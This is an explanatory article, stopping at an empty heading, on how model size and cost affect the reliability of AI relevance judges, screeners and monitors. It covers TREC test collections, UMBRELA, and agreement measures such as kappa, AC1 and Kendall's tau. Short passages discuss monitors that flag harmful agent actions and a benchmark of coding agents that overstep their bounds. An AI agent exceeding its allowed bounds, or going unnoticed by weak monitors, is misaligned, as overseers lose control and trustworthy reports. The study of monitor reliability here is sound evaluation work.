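# How model size affects the reliability of AI judges, screeners and monitors

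## What do relevance judges, screeners and monitors do, and what does "small" mean?

Language models now do much of the sorting that people once did by hand, and some that nobody did before. They label search results as relevant or irrelevant, discard documents that a human reviewer need not read, and check other AI systems' logs for signs of misbehaviour. Because the volumes are large, whoever pays for this work has good reason to pick the cheapest model that does it well enough. How small that model can be depends on the job and on how serious its errors would be. The best evidence comes from search (information retrieval), where people have labelled documents by hand for decades and researchers can compare a model's labels with theirs.

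### Building a search test collection

Search researchers compare systems on test collections, a design that goes back to experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection as a body of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels for how well a document answers a query. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year.

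*Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical test collection, which holds 8.8 million short passages. The organisers sent out 200 queries, and each participating group returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 passages per query. One system's lists for all the queries make up a run, and 14 groups submitted 59 runs.

Nobody can read 8.8 million passages for every query, so NIST uses pooling. In outline, it merges the top results of the runs, drops the duplicates, and pays assessors to label only what is in the pool. In 2020 the budget stretched to 54 of the 200 queries and 11,386 labels, or about 210 per query. The assessors used four grades:

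- 3, perfectly relevant: the whole passage is about the query, and it answers it exactly.
- 2, highly relevant: a reader can find an answer in the passage, but it is unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: the passage is on the topic but does not answer the query.
- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the query.

About 68% of the labels were 0 and fewer than 6% were 3.

Pooling can underrate a new kind of system, because scoring programs usually count an unlabelled passage as irrelevant and so give no credit for good passages that none of the pooled runs found. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports that neural systems beat older methods that year, whereas some earlier studies had found no such gain. It lists the presence of neural systems in the pools as one possible reason for the difference.

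The labels then turn each run into a number. The main measure in the 2020 track was nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), which Craswell and colleagues chose because it uses all four grades and concentrates on the results that users see first. Each passage contributes its label, *g*, divided by a discount that grows with its rank, *i*:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

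Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an invented query has only two useful passages, labelled 3 and 2. If a run ranks the passage labelled 2 first, an irrelevant passage second and the passage labelled 3 third, its sum is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The sum for the ideal order is 3 + 1.26 = 4.26, so the run scores 0.82 on this query. A run's final score is its average over all queries, and the leaderboard ranks runs by that average.

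Labels account for most of the expense. Faggioli and colleagues report that TREC-8, held in 1999, had 50 queries and 129 systems, and that assessors spent over 700 hours judging more than 86,000 pooled documents, at a cost of about $15,000. That is roughly half a minute and 17 cents per label.

### One judgment by a model

A language model can stand in for the assessor. The most widely used way to do this is UMBRELA, an open-source prompt and tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (*UMBRELA*, 2024) built to reproduce a method from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The prompt contains no worked examples. It starts with the four grades, in nearly the same words that NIST's assessors received, and adds a rule for borderline cases (a 2 if the passage has something very important but also extra material, a 3 only if it deals entirely with the topic). The query and the passage come next. The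 model must then consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches it (M) and how trustworthy the passage is (T), and decide on a final whole-number score (O). It must return only that score, without its reasoning.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, print one case in full. The query is "what are best foods to lower cholesterol". The passage explains that there are two forms of fibre, that soluble fibre turns to gel during digestion, and that research has shown it to lower cholesterol. It lists oat bran, barley, nuts, seeds, beans and some fruits and vegetables as sources of soluble fibre, and ends with the sources of insoluble fibre. The human assessor gave the passage a 2. This fits the definition because the passage names the foods, but the reader has to put two sentences together to get the answer, and part of the passage is about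 something else. Farzi and Dietz say that one could argue for a higher grade.

Four models graded the pair. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 all gave it a 2. FLAN-T5-large, by far the smallest, gave it a 3, which is one grade too high. This error would not show up in any measure that only separates relevant passages (2 and 3) from the rest (0 and 1).

The models also formatted their answers differently. DeepSeek V3 returned the score in the required form, Llama-3.3-70B listed its sub-scores for M, T and O, and FLAN-T5-large printed only a digit. Farzi and Dietz therefore needed a small program to find the score in each reply, and it recorded a 0 when it found none. This happened in fewer than 2% of Llama-3-8B's replies and almost never with the others, but it means a formatting error can be recorded as a judgment of "irrelevant". Across whole collections, the larger models in the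 study matched the human labels more often, while the leaderboards changed much less.

### What an error costs in each job

A judge is a person or model whose labels are used to score and compare systems. People act on the average over thousands of labels rather than on any single one. Suppose the judge in the invented query above wrongly labels the 2 as a 3. The run's score on that query rises from 0.82 to 0.92, but its average over 54 queries moves by less than 0.002. The two best passage runs of 2020 were about that far apart (0.8031 and 0.8011), so one bad label could matter when comparing them, but not when comparing either with the weakest run, which scored 0.04. The bad label would also change the scores of other runs that returned the same passage.

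*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) shows the averaging in real data. NIST's assessors covered only 22 of the 105 queries, and a group of models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small open models also labelled results. The models' labels and the human labels produced closely matching rankings of whole runs, but the scores for single queries scattered much more widely. Averaging removes errors that fall on all systems alike, but not errors that favour one of them.

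A screener discards most items and passes the rest to a more expensive model or a person, an arrangement called a cascade. Passing on a useless item wastes a little time at the next stage, but a useful item that is dropped is lost to all later stages. Part of the 2020 track worked this way. Groups that entered the reranking task all received the same 1,000 passages per query, which a simple word-matching formula, BM25, had picked out of the 8.8 million. Weighted by grade, those lists held about 71% of the relevant material that a perfect list would have. Because a reranker cannot restore a missing passage, all 18 reranking runs share that figure, from the best run of the year to some of the worst.

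How much the missing 29% matters depends on what the user needs. The two best passage runs by nDCG@10 were both reranking runs, so the loss had little effect on their scores, since enough good passages remained to fill ten places. A lawyer or medical reviewer who must find every relevant document would have lost more than a quarter of them without knowing which. For that use, the important measure is the screener's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of truly relevant items it keeps.

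A monitor watches another system's behaviour and raises an alarm on rare bad cases. If an AI agent takes 100,000 actions and ten are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alarms. Only nine of them will be real, and one harmful action will go through. A search judge with the same error rates would rarely change the order of a leaderboard, because its errors tend to average out over many judgments. The monitor's users have to find the nine real alarms among about a thousand false ones, and correct decisions about other actions don't undo the harm from the one it missed.

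### What "small" can refer to

The simplest measure of size is the total number of parameters, the numeric weights that a model learns in training. FLAN-T5-large has 783 million, Llama-3-8B has 8 billion and Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion. This total determines how much memory a model needs.

In many recent models, the total number of parameters no longer determines how much computation each token (a word or piece of a word) takes. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only the weights picked, plus those outside the experts, are used in the computation, and these are called the active parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives total and active counts for two models with downloadable weights. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, while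 the smaller has 20.9 billion and 32. Both use four experts at a time, so the larger has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller has 3.6 billion. The larger model takes up nearly five times as much memory as the smaller but needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token.

Which of two models is larger can depend on whether we count total or active parameters. Farzi and Dietz incorrectly list DeepSeek V3 at about 145 billion parameters with 2.8 billion active; the developer's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion and 37 billion. DeepSeek V3 is therefore almost ten times larger than Llama-3.3-70B by total parameters but about half as large by active parameters, since Llama uses all of its weights for every token. A finding that "the larger model judged better" is ambiguous unless the count is specified.

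Neither total nor active parameter count alone determines how well a model performs. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting beat three models of similar or greater total size that had at least twice as many active parameters. Performance also depends partly on a model's generation, meaning when and how its developer trained it. Comparisons across sizes often include differences in generation too. Llama-3.3-70B is both newer and larger than Llama-3-8B, and FLAN-T5-large is older than both.

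Then there is reasoning effort, or how much text a model writes for itself before it answers. Users of the gpt-oss models can set it to low, medium or high. OpenAI's scores, in per cent and without tools, show how far it can replace size:

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
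| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

In mathematics, the small model at high effort nearly matches the large model. On health conversations, more effort barely helps the small model, which still scores well below the large model at low effort. OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. It is not obvious whether judging relevance is more like solving a mathematics problem or answering a health question, and it probably varies with the query.

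Developers such as OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for their closed models, so price is often the only public sign of size. But a small model that reasons at length can cost more per label than a large one that answers at once, even if its price per token is lower. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, whereas an UMBRELA reply takes only a few.

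### Why "small" is a moving target

However "small" is measured, the ability available at a given size or price changes over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

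Human assessors cost 17 cents per label in TREC-8, and o3-mini would have cost more. At Luna's price, labeling the whole pool of 86,000 documents would cost about $34. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because the models' prices are per exam question rather than per relevance label.

The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases it on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves labelling. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for quality, posted prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token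 prices fell. The estimates cover different situations. A laboratory that keeps the same labelling task and moves to the cheapest adequate model each year should see a fall closer to Roodman and Bye's figure, while one that always buys the newest reasoning model may see no saving.

Models that people can run themselves have also improved. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Studies of model judges take months to run and publish, so the "small" models in them are usually a generation or two old when the results come out. If an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 fails at some task, that is evidence about models of that ability, but only weak evidence about the 8-billion-parameter models of 2026.

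The choice of model still matters as prices fall, because the number of judgments can be enormous. Labeling all 8.8 million passages for each of the 54 queries from 2020 would take 477 million judgments. Even at 0.04 cents each, they would cost about $190,000 for one modest test collection.

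## How is agreement between judges measured?

Someone who wants to replace a human assessor with a model can check how often the model's labels match the person's and whether both sets of labels rank search systems in the same order. A model can do badly on the first check and well on the second. Every agreement formula in use leaves something out, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it and on what mix of items.

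### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others, as in data from DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 track described in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026). Participants' systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust each of 30 news articles. For each article, human assessors listed the answers that a good report should contain, then recorded whether each report supported an answer, partly supported it, contradicted it or had nothing on it ("none"). Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the same labeling task, and it matched the assessors on 86.7% of the labels. But 86.4% of the assessors' labels were "none", so a program that always answered "none" would have done about as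 well.

Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items to which the first and second judge give label *k*. The chance term $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random in those proportions. In DRAGUN, κ was 0.50, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.73. The model's agreement was therefore 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 27. The program that always prints "none" has a κ of exactly 0.

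Plain κ counts every mismatch equally. A judge that gives a 3 where the assessor gave a 2 loses as much as one that gives a 0. Weighted κ charges for distance instead:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_i b_j}$$

The term $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first judge labels *i* and the second labels *j*, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, usually the gap between the two grades or its square. With squared penalties, the penalty for calling a 3 a 0 is nine times the penalty for calling it a 2. The result depends on the choice of penalties.

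Search researchers more often merge grades. Farzi and Dietz, for example, report κ on all four grades and again with 0 and 1 merged as irrelevant and 2 and 3 as relevant. The cutoff between relevant and irrelevant also affects κ. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) tested a judge that follows a detailed rubric on the TREC 2019 passages. Its κ was 0.25 on four grades, 0.38 when only 0 counted as irrelevant, and 0.46 when both 0 and 1 did.

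Krippendorff's α has a similar form but works with any number of judges and tolerates missing labels:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the labels that different judges gave the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the judges' labels pooled together. Because of the pooling, α penalises a judge more than κ does for using the labels in different proportions from the other judges. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) analyses the LLMJudge challenge, a 2024 contest in which one entry marked only 90 of 4,423 passages as relevant, while human assessors had marked 1,185. The entry's κ on this two-way split was 0.03 and its α was −0.09.

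### How the mix of items changes κ

Consider a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. It marks 90% of the relevant passages relevant and 90% of the irrelevant ones irrelevant, so its raw agreement with the truth is 90% whatever the mix. If half the passages are relevant, $p_e$ is 0.5 and κ is 0.80. Now suppose that only 50 passages in 1,000 are relevant. The judge marks 45 of those relevant, along with 95 of the 950 irrelevant ones, or 140 in all. Then

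$$p_e=0.05\times0.14+0.95\times0.86=0.824,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.9-0.824}{1-0.824}\approx0.43$$

Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. It is only partly a defect, because the judge's "relevant" labels really are less trustworthy now that two-thirds of them are wrong. It becomes a problem when people compare κ across collections. About 15% of the human labels in the TREC 2020 collection were a 2 or a 3, compared with 27% in the LLMJudge test set, according to counts from Dewan and colleagues and Rahmani and colleagues. The judge in the example would get a κ of 0.67 on the first and 0.76 on the second with the same skill.

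Gwet's AC1 is a popular remedy. It has the same form as κ but a different chance term:

$$\mathrm{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

*K* is the number of possible labels and $\pi_k$ is the share of label *k*, averaged over the judges. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this chance term cannot exceed 0.5, whereas the chance term in κ approaches 1 when nearly all items belong to one class. For DRAGUN, AC1 was 0.85, close to the raw agreement of 86.7%, while κ was 0.50.

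*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) adopts AC1 for search because κ collapsed towards zero in groups of passages that nearly all had the same label. But AC1 has a serious weakness of its own, which appears when we add a judge that answers "irrelevant" every time:

| Share of items relevant | Raw agreement, 0.9/0.9 judge | κ, 0.9/0.9 judge | AC1, 0.9/0.9 judge | AC1, judge that always answers "irrelevant" |
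|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At 5%, AC1 is higher for the judge that finds nothing. Similarly, on the DRAGUN labels, a program that always prints "none" would get an AC1 of about 0.86, about the same as gpt-oss-120b. AC1 is steadier than κ, but when one class dominates, a high AC1 is not evidence that a judge can recognise the other class.

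A low κ can also reflect a real failure by the judge that people wrongly explain away. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports near-zero and even negative κ between several model judges and human annotators on rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. It attributes this largely to the prevalence paradox. But suppose that 5 actions in 1,000 are violations and a judge flags five different ones. Raw agreement is 99%, AC1 is 0.99 and κ is just below 0. Only κ reflects that the judge missed every violation. A better reason to be cautious about a low κ is that κ is unstable with so few positives. If one of the judge's five flags had been correct, κ would have been 0.20.

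### Sensitivity and specificity

Reporting the two error rates separately avoids the problem. In terms of true and false positives and negatives,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Each rate is calculated within one class, so changing the proportions of the two classes doesn't affect either rate, provided that the items within each class stay equally hard. But both rates require yes-or-no labels and a reference that counts as the truth. They also aren't enough to work out what share of a judge's positive labels will be right, because that depends on the class proportions too.

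Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that people should choose judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or by balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which always ranks judges in the same order. Their reason is a short derivation. Suppose a judge estimates how often a system misbehaves, and the true rate is *x*. The judge will report

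$$y=\text{sensitivity}\cdot x+(1-\text{specificity})(1-x)$$

If the true difference between two systems is Δ*x*, the reported difference is *J*·Δ*x*. When both rates are 0.9, *J* is 0.8, so a true gap of ten percentage points is reported as eight. This relationship holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for violations among 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A finds 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (90% to 85%) and a higher κ, calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38). A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. But A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only for someone who would accept at least four more false alarms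 to catch one more violation.

They also object that κ and related measures assess consistency between two sources of labels, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. This objection is strong when experts can settle whether something is a violation, but weaker for relevance, where a label is one assessor's opinion and another may not share it. A measure that treats the two judges symmetrically is easier to defend there.

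### Comparing leaderboards

Kendall's τ ignores individual labels and looks at pairs of systems. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If the two leaderboards agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D*,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, so a Kendall's τ of 0.9 means one pair in twenty is reversed. Many papers also give Spearman's ρ, which compares each system's rank on the two leaderboards. ρ tends to be higher than τ, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the LLMJudge challenge, for example, the lowest τ was 0.83 and the lowest ρ was 0.94.

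Suppose the human labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. One model judge swaps the best two and gets B, A, C, D, E. Another swaps the worst two and gets A, B, C, E, D. Each orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both, even though only the second judge correctly identifies the best system.

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, proposed a version that gives more weight to the top, τ-AP:

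$$\tau_{AP}=\frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{C(i)}{i-1}-1$$

For the system at rank *i* of the judge's leaderboard, *C*(*i*) is the number of systems above it that are correctly placed there. Dividing *C*(*i*) by *i* − 1, the total number of systems above it, gives the fraction that are correctly placed. One error makes the only comparison at rank 2 wrong, but only one of the four at rank 5. For the swap at the top, the four fractions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and τ-AP is 0.50. For the swap at the bottom, they are 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, and τ-AP is 0.875.

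Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced, asks how many systems the two lists share at each depth:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the top *d* systems that the lists have in common, and *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. With *p* = 0.7 and overlap counted as full from fifth place down, the swap at the top gives 0.70 and the swap at the bottom gives 0.97.

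Yilmaz and colleagues note that researchers often treat two leaderboards as "effectively equivalent" when τ is 0.9 or more. They rescored the TREC-8 systems using human labels pooled from only the top six results of each run. Between the resulting ranking and the one based on the full labels, τ was 0.898 for all systems but 0.156 for the best ten.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared leaderboards based on GPT-4's labels with leaderboards based on human labels for five years of TREC. When runs were scored with nDCG, the 2020 collection had the highest τ of the five (0.90) but the lowest RBO (0.54), while 2019 had the lowest τ (0.80) and an RBO of 0.93. Some of the disagreement may come from the queries, because GPT-4 labelled different ones from those the assessors labelled. Top-weighted measures such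 as RBO can also change sharply when the leading runs swap places. Like τ, they depend only on order, so a swap between two nearly equal leaders counts as much as a swap between a clear winner and a clear loser, even though reversing two runs as close as the best two of 2020 is hardly a mistake.

### How the choice of systems changes τ

Including clearly weak systems can raise τ, because each one forms an easy pair with every good system. Suppose a judge gets five of the ten pairs among the five best systems wrong, for a τ of 0. If 15 weak systems are added and the judge places them all correctly, there are 190 pairs and still only five errors. τ rises to 0.95, but the judge is still no better than a coin toss at choosing among the best five.

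In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) found a milder form of this in the TREC 2024 RAG track. The τ between rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and those based on human labels was 0.89 over all 75 runs, about 0.85 among the best 60, and 0.51 among the best 20. At 0.51, the two rankings put nearly one pair in four in opposite orders. Clarke and Dietz concede that some of this may be statistical noise, since only 27 queries had human labels. Any second judge, human or model, would probably get a lower τ on runs of similar quality, so the drop to 0.51 doesn't by itself show that the model is worse than a person would be. Measuring a second human's τ on the same 20 runs would settle this.

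Adding systems can also lower τ. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) built six artificial rankings from the human labels, one perfect and five with deliberate errors. On the 2020 queries, Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 14 of their 15 pairs correctly, for a τ of 0.867. When they added eight real systems, most of which used language models to rank, τ fell to 0.143 because the judge placed those systems too high. τ therefore depends on the set of systems as well as the judge, and a value measured on one set may not hold for another.

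### Label agreement and τ in the LLMJudge challenge

The choice between κ and τ would matter little if better label agreement reliably gave better leaderboards. The LLMJudge challenge is the largest direct test of this. Eight teams, including the organisers, submitted 42 sets of labels for the same 4,423 query–passage pairs, which covered 25 queries from TREC 2023. They used many different prompts and models ranging from FLAN-T5-large to GPT-4o, and five sets came from models with extra training for the task. Rahmani and colleagues compared each set with the human labels and used it to rank the systems that took part in TREC that year.

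On four grades κ ran from 0.06 to 0.29, while τ stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. The two had little to do with each other, as some of the entries show:

| Entry | κ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt | 0.286 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on TREC 2019–2022 labels and the challenge's practice set | 0.259 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3-8B, grading four criteria separately and then combining them | 0.183 | 0.948 |
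| Llama-3-8B, trained on TREC 2019–2021 labels | 0.176 | 0.952 |
| GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt | 0.075 | 0.918 |

The first row has the highest κ of all 42 entries, and the fourth has the highest τ. Across all entries, the correlation between κ and τ is about 0.17, and it falls to −0.13 without three weak entries from one team. Rahmani and colleagues write that a higher κ on the two-way split tends to go with a higher τ, and they name the entries in the third and fourth rows among their examples, but those two have the seventh- and fifth-lowest κ on that split.

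This is possible because every wrong label counts against κ, while errors that affect all systems equally have little effect on τ, which is computed from the systems' average scores. One Llama-3-8B entry never gave a 3, so its κ for separating 3s from other labels was 0, but its τ was 0.944.

All 42 values of τ lie close together, perhaps because easy pairs raise them all. This limits the result, since it leaves little variation for κ to explain. Label agreement must also matter when it is very low. In the experiment by Balog and colleagues, the smallest judge, Gemini 1 Nano, had a κ of about 0 and produced leaderboards with a τ of −0.25 on one collection and 0.01 on the other. Among judges with higher κ, κ is a poor guide to which will rank systems best. *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024), by the team behind the four-criteria entry, reports that discussions at the challenge's workshop gave priority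 to τ because the purpose was to find the best systems.

### Verbal bands and the choice of measure

Papers often describe κ values in words, but they do so inconsistently. The best κ in the LLMJudge challenge, 0.286, is "fair" on the widely used scale of Landis and Koch. Dewan and colleagues call values from about 0.20 to 0.45 "moderate". *JudgeBlender* (2024) reserves "moderate" for values above 0.6, and Rahmani and colleagues describe entries with a κ above 0.27 and an α around 0.49 as showing "strong agreement". The bands are conventions that don't reflect the consequences of an error, and applying them to different measures can give the same data different labels. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians' diagnoses of the same patients had a κ of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

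τ is the natural measure for a judge that ranks systems, provided that researchers compute it on systems as close in quality as the ones they need to compare, and add a top-weighted measure when they care about which system is best. κ is still worth reporting too, because a high τ with a low κ means that many of the judge's errors cancelled out for these systems, and they may not cancel out for other systems.

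A screener should be judged mainly on its sensitivity and on the number of items it passes on, which determines how much is left to check. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant studies that a model wrongly excludes. Summary scores can hide this loss. Collot and colleagues' two judges have almost the same F1 (0.45 for A and 0.47 for B), a common score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are right. Used as screeners, A would miss 20 of the 83 relevant items and B would miss 36.

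A monitor is best measured by its sensitivity at a false-positive rate low enough for people to check every alarm. Raw agreement and AC1 are nearly useless for this, since a monitor that never raises an alarm scores nearly 1 on both. The test set also needs enough real violations to estimate sensitivity. With only five, catching one more changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

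## How far do human judges agree with each other?

To judge whether a model's κ of 0.29 against a human assessor is poor, we need to know what κ a second person would get on the same items. Search researchers have measured agreement between people for decades. Trained people often disagree about individual documents, but different people's labels usually rank search systems in nearly the same order.

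### Changing the assessor

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether TREC's leaderboards depend on who judges the documents. Voorhees used 48 topics from TREC-4, each a written statement of what a searcher wants. The assessor who wrote each topic had already judged its whole pool of documents. Two other assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents the first had marked relevant and up to 200 of those marked irrelevant, chosen at random if there were more. NIST used 14 assessors in all. Choosing one of the three assessors for each topic gives 3^48 possible sets of labels, any of which TREC might have ended up with. Voorhees scored the runs with different sets and compared the resulting leaderboards.

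She measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. The overlap between the topic's author and each of the other two assessors was 0.42 and 0.49. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, shows that these figures are too high for the whole pool. The sample held 91% of the documents that the topic's author had marked relevant but only 14% of the rest, so it missed most of the documents that only a second assessor would have marked relevant. The overlap falls to about 0.30 and 0.35 when extrapolated to the whole pool.

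On these estimates, the author marks 82 of every 1,000 pooled documents as relevant. The first of the other two assessors accepts 42 of those, rejects the other 40, and accepts 48 that the author rejected. The two agree on 91% of the documents, but κ is only about 0.44. The other assessor's κ with the author is almost the same.

The leaderboards barely changed. NIST gives a mean τ of 0.938, or about 16 reversed pairs out of 528 for the 33 runs in TREC-4's main task. Voorhees also tested TREC-6, where a team at the University of Waterloo produced the second set of labels. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports that τ ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across both collections. It also says an earlier study attributed similarly stable rankings to averaging over queries and to people disagreeing mainly about borderline documents.

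Systems' scores are less stable than their order. In her lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, so only comparisons made with the same labels are very informative. Her τ covers all the runs, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree on the best few.

### Judges with less expertise

Voorhees's assessors all did this work for NIST or had built search systems themselves. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) asked how much expertise a judge needs, which is the human version of asking how large a model must be. They compared "gold" judges, who had written the topics and were experts in the task behind them; "silver" judges, who were experts but had not written the topics; and "bronze" judges, who were not experts and had not written the topics.

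All three groups agreed poorly on labels, but the silver judges' rankings of the search systems were much closer to the gold judges' rankings than the bronze judges' were. Palotti and colleagues report that on 33 topics from TREC 2007, the τ between gold and silver rankings was 0.96 by one measure of search quality and 0.94 by another. Between gold and bronze it was 0.73 and 0.66. This means that silver judges reversed the gold order of 2% or 3% of the pairs of systems, and bronze judges reversed about 14% to 17%. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to substitute for experts. Silver judges had not written the topics either, so the bronze judges' lack of expertise in the task is the more likely cause of the larger difference.

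All 42 sets of model labels in the LLMJudge challenge had a higher τ than these bronze judges. But the two results come from different systems and topics, so this is only weak evidence that the models were better than non-experts.

Palotti and colleagues ran a similar test on medical searches. Laypeople had written the queries after seeing images or videos of a condition, and the judges decided whether a web page supported the correct diagnosis. The official labels came from five medical students paid €20 an hour. Two students had judged the same pages for 13 of the 66 queries, and swapping one student's labels for the other's gave a τ of 0.90 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the labels for the other 53 queries stayed the same.

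The researchers then had two other groups judge the pages for 44 of the queries: unpaid medical students, as a class exercise, and lay volunteers from research laboratories. As a floor, they also assigned labels at random. The table gives each group's τ with the paid students' labels, first when scoring systems by the share of relevant pages in the top ten (P@10) and then by mean average precision (MAP), which takes in the whole ranking:

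| Source of labels | τ, P@10 | τ, MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Lay volunteers | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Neither the unpaid students nor the volunteers could replace the paid students. When the systems were scored by MAP, the unpaid students' labels ranked them hardly better than random labels did. Random labels probably do this well because they still reward a system for returning pages from the judged pool. The unpaid students had medical knowledge but little time and no training in the task, and they tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query. For example, the query "fingernail bruises" was about onycholysis, the separation of the nail from its bed. A page about ordinary bruises fits those words but would not support the diagnosis. The volunteers had training and no time limit but lacked the medical knowledge.

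Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, show a similar pattern. Faggioli and colleagues write that crowdsourcing made judgments much cheaper but substantially lowered their quality. Several studies still found crowd workers a workable alternative to trained assessors if non-experts could understand the subject and the researchers controlled the quality of the work.

### Short queries with no description

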